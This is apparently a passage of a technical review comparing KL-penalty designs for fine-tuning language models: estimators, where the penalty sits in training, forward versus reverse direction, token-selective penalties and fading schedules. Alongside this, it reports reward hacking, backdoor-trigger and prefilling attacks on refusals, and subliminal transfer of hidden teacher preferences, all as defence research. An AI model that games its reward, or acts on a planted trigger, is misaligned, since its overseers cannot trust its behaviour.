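k₁ also has the right average value, though it usually varies more from sample to sample than k₃, while k₂ gives a biased value. The gradient depends on where the developer puts the estimate as well as on the formula.

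An estimate in the reward is a fixed number that raises or lowers a response's score, whereas the software differentiates an estimate in the loss. Differentiating k₁ removes the reference model and leaves the gradient of ln π, which averages to zero over the policy's samples because probabilities always sum to one. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose training with k₁ in the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty.

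They also prove that k₂ in the loss has the same average gradient as k₁ in the reward if the samples come from the current policy and the whole response counts as one action. So k₂ gives the correct gradient there, even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares k₁ and k₃ in both positions, using 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models trained on mathematics. The table adds k₂ from Liu and colleagues' analysis.

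| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | Reverse KL over the whole response | Stable |
| k₁ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k₂ in the loss | Reverse KL, if the response is one action | Not in this comparison |
| k₃ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k₃ in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

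Of the two stable versions, k₁ in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage with the Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. With the Llama model, it averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. The correct gradient helped both models, but only the Qwen model gained more on the untrained subjects, where the preservation reason would predict the larger gain.

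A token-by-token penalty in the loss also fails to account for how early tokens affect later divergence. Suppose two openings are each as likely under the policy as under the reference, but one leads to text that diverges by 5 nats. The loss penalises the later text but does not discourage the opening that led to it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, correct this by penalising each token for the log-ratios of all the tokens from that point to the end of the response.

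Yao and colleagues also found that putting the penalty in the reward made GRPO collapse for all three of their models, which seems to contradict the advice in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The results probably differ because GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, while the algorithms tested in *A Comedy of Estimators* do not. If every response to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only in the penalty, and the division enlarges those differences until their standard deviation is 1, however small β is. Yao and colleagues therefore add their correction after GRPO has scaled the rewards.

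With this correction, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters solved 45% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition within 16 attempts, compared with 22% with the penalty in the loss and 27% with no penalty. The correction does not always help. On the same test, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 42% with it and 51% with the ordinary loss penalty. The correction is still the appropriate form for the Bayesian and reward-hacking reasons, because both concern the probability of the whole response.

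### Forward or reverse?

In the ARMOR experiments, penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall in the model's competition score. At β = 1 the score stopped falling, but the model also stopped improving. Raising β greatly reduced reverse KL, while forward KL fell much more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy had kept only a few of the reference model's solution methods, a loss that reverse KL penalises only lightly.

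The estimator complicates this explanation. Their main runs used k₃ in the loss, and k₃'s average gradient at each token is that of forward KL. Runs with k₂ failed in the same way. The more likely obstacle is that both estimators are computed only on the policy's own samples. Suppose the reference model starts 30% of its responses with a certain method, and the policy now starts only one in 10,000 that way. k₃ pushes the probability of that opening back up with a weight of about 3,000, but only when the policy samples it, and most batches contain no such sample.

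Sampling from the reference model avoids this problem. For each question, Huang and colleagues added one correct response from the reference to the policy's own responses. This alone stabilised training. They also optimised a weighted mixture of the two models, which raised peak performance further. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. They chose checkpoints by their results on one of the three competitions, which probably inflates the averages a little.

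In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply a forward KL penalty only to problems the base model nearly always solves, which they identify before training by sampling several responses to each problem. Policies trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with none, could answer only about 85% of the problems they had previously solved. The forward penalty largely prevented this loss and improved accuracy on mathematics and database queries.

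This design also saves memory because the base model generates the responses before training starts, so no reference model has to run alongside the policy. The gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on those responses. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own earlier responses caused severe forgetting when it was the only training, so the method may need to be combined with fresh samples.

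Yao and colleagues found the opposite about direction. With k₃ and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reverse KL beat forward KL on five of six mathematics tests. They suggest that forward KL kept the model's output more varied than mathematics requires. But they estimated forward KL from the policy's own samples, so their estimate has the weakness described above. They also measured success on the new task rather than retention of old ones.

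Changing the direction of the penalty also does not make up for a weak one. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that under a fixed KL penalty, or a penalty on the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, the optimal policy concentrates on one solution strategy once that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. In the running example at β = 0.1, however, a forward penalty leaves B with a probability of 1.4%, compared with about 6 in 100 million under a reverse penalty. But the forward penalty also leaves the worst response, A, with 2.3%, because it keeps probability on whatever the reference model often writes. This is a good reason to apply it only to correct responses or to problems the reference model can solve, as the two methods above do.

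### Different penalties for different tokens

A uniform penalty gives a change in punctuation the same weight as a change in plan. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a case where a few tokens decide the result. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits while writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums. Most of the steps were familiar, but the model tended to fail where it had to copy the extra digit, and a mistake there almost always made the answer wrong. Its predictions were also noticeably less certain at those tokens.

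They therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, raised to a power. Certainty is 1 when the model is sure of the next token and 0 when every token is equally likely. With a power of 10, a token at certainty 0.99 keeps 90% of its penalty and one at 0.8 keeps 11%. The model learned the longer sums much better than with the standard penalty, under which its probability of choosing the right digit kept falling back towards its old value. The method would not help a model that is confidently wrong, which was the problem with the swapped algebra.

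Later methods apply similar distinctions to larger models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, loosen the constraints on uncertain tokens, which they associate with reasoning, and tighten them on confident tokens to preserve factual knowledge. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also strengthens the penalty on some confident tokens, but does so to keep the policy's output from becoming too uniform.

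Refusals depend heavily on how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tests a supervised fine-tuning method that constrains the first five tokens strongly and the rest weakly. The method multiplies the usual gradient at token t by

2 / [1 + (π/ρ)^βₜ]

where ρ is the aligned model's probability of the token. At the start π equals ρ, so the weight is 1. Once a token has become three times as likely, the weight is 0.2 at βₜ = 2, the setting for tokens two to five, and 0.95 at βₜ = 0.1, the setting after the fifth. The table gives results for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The attack rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

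| Fine-tuning data | Attack rate, ordinary (%) | Attack rate, constrained (%) | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | | |
| Harmful answers after a hidden trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9 | 10.9 | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

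The constraint preserved most refusals and reduced performance little except in mathematics, though a Gemma model lost nothing there either. But it preserves only the safety the aligned model already had. Before any fine-tuning, an attacker who supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer got the Llama model to continue it 42% of the time, and constraining the opening tokens does not fix this weakness.

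*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by what they are instead of where they occur. It compares an aligned model with its pretrained version on harmful requests and finds the words whose probability rose most with alignment, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Making 50 of these words more likely in a pretrained Qwen model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. With 50 random words, the rate was 35%.

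During fine-tuning, they penalise forward KL on these words alone. A uniform KL penalty had failed because a weak one let refusals disappear and a strong one blocked the new task. They also found that the aligned model can be a poor reference when a training example contains a harmful answer, because predicting each next word after harmful text can make its refusal words less likely. They therefore blend in the predictions it makes without the user's prompt. In their experiments, attack rates were 6–9% on one benchmark and 14–30% on another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

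Selective penalties suit a developer who knows which behaviour to protect. They are a poor defence against unknown faults in a reward, because the model could exploit those faults through tokens that the penalty doesn't cover.

### When the penalty can fade

A student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data that never mention them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) instructed teacher models to favour particular animals and had them write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed wrong solutions and any that named the animal, then fine-tuned students on the rest. The students started from the same weights as their teachers.

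Liminal training adds a forward KL penalty measured from the base model on the training responses. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero. Across five models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. Average accuracy in mathematics rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training. The one sizeable loss was in the Llama model, which scored 7 points lower in mathematics with liminal training than with ordinary fine-tuning.

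The penalty's timing mattered as well as its strength. Applying it only during the first pass gave a better balance between mathematics and animal preference than a constant penalty. Applying it only in the last pass, or increasing it during training, gave a worse balance. Yanagisawa and colleagues suggest that a late penalty comes after the student has acquired the trait. However, their measure averages the animal's probability over all of training, so delaying the trait improves the result somewhat even if the student acquires it later.

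This schedule suits a small, fixed dataset whose unwanted signal affects the model early in training. It would be risky against emergent misalignment, where Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty let the misalignment spread. It also suits long reinforcement learning runs less well, because the policy may learn a new way to cheat at any time. In large systems, keeping some penalty on throughout can also stabilise training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, a penalty of β = 0.005 did so when the responses came from copies of the policy that were 5 to 20 updates old.

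### A test for which reasons apply

A developer can find out which reasons apply by imagining that one problem has gone away and asking whether the penalty would still be useful. The developer could imagine first that the reward is perfect on every training response, then that labelers continuously compare fresh responses, and finally that nobody cares about the old tasks.

| Reason | Perfect reward | Continuous relabelling | Old tasks don't matter |
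|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Remains if variety matters | Remains | Remains |
| Old abilities | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Reward accuracy | Disappears | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Reward hacking | Disappears | Remains for loopholes in tests and faults labelers miss | Remains |
| Inspection | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A perfect reward doesn't protect old abilities, because it scores only responses to the training prompts. Developers would also still need inspection to establish that the reward was perfect and that the policy behaves well on other prompts.

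Ackermann and colleagues came close to running this test. When they replaced a fallible judge with an exact check, the penalty's large benefit to their bigger model disappeared. The penalty had therefore helped by limiting the harm done by the judge's faults.

A developer training a model on mathematics with a reliable answer check still has reason to keep it close to a reference model: to preserve its other abilities, keep its reasoning readable for inspection, and perhaps maintain variety among correct answers. Preserving other abilities requires applying the penalty on prompts from other tasks. Keeping the reasoning readable requires a penalty on the reasoning text, relative to a model whose reasoning people can still follow. Maintaining variety requires at most a weak reverse KL penalty on the mathematics prompts.
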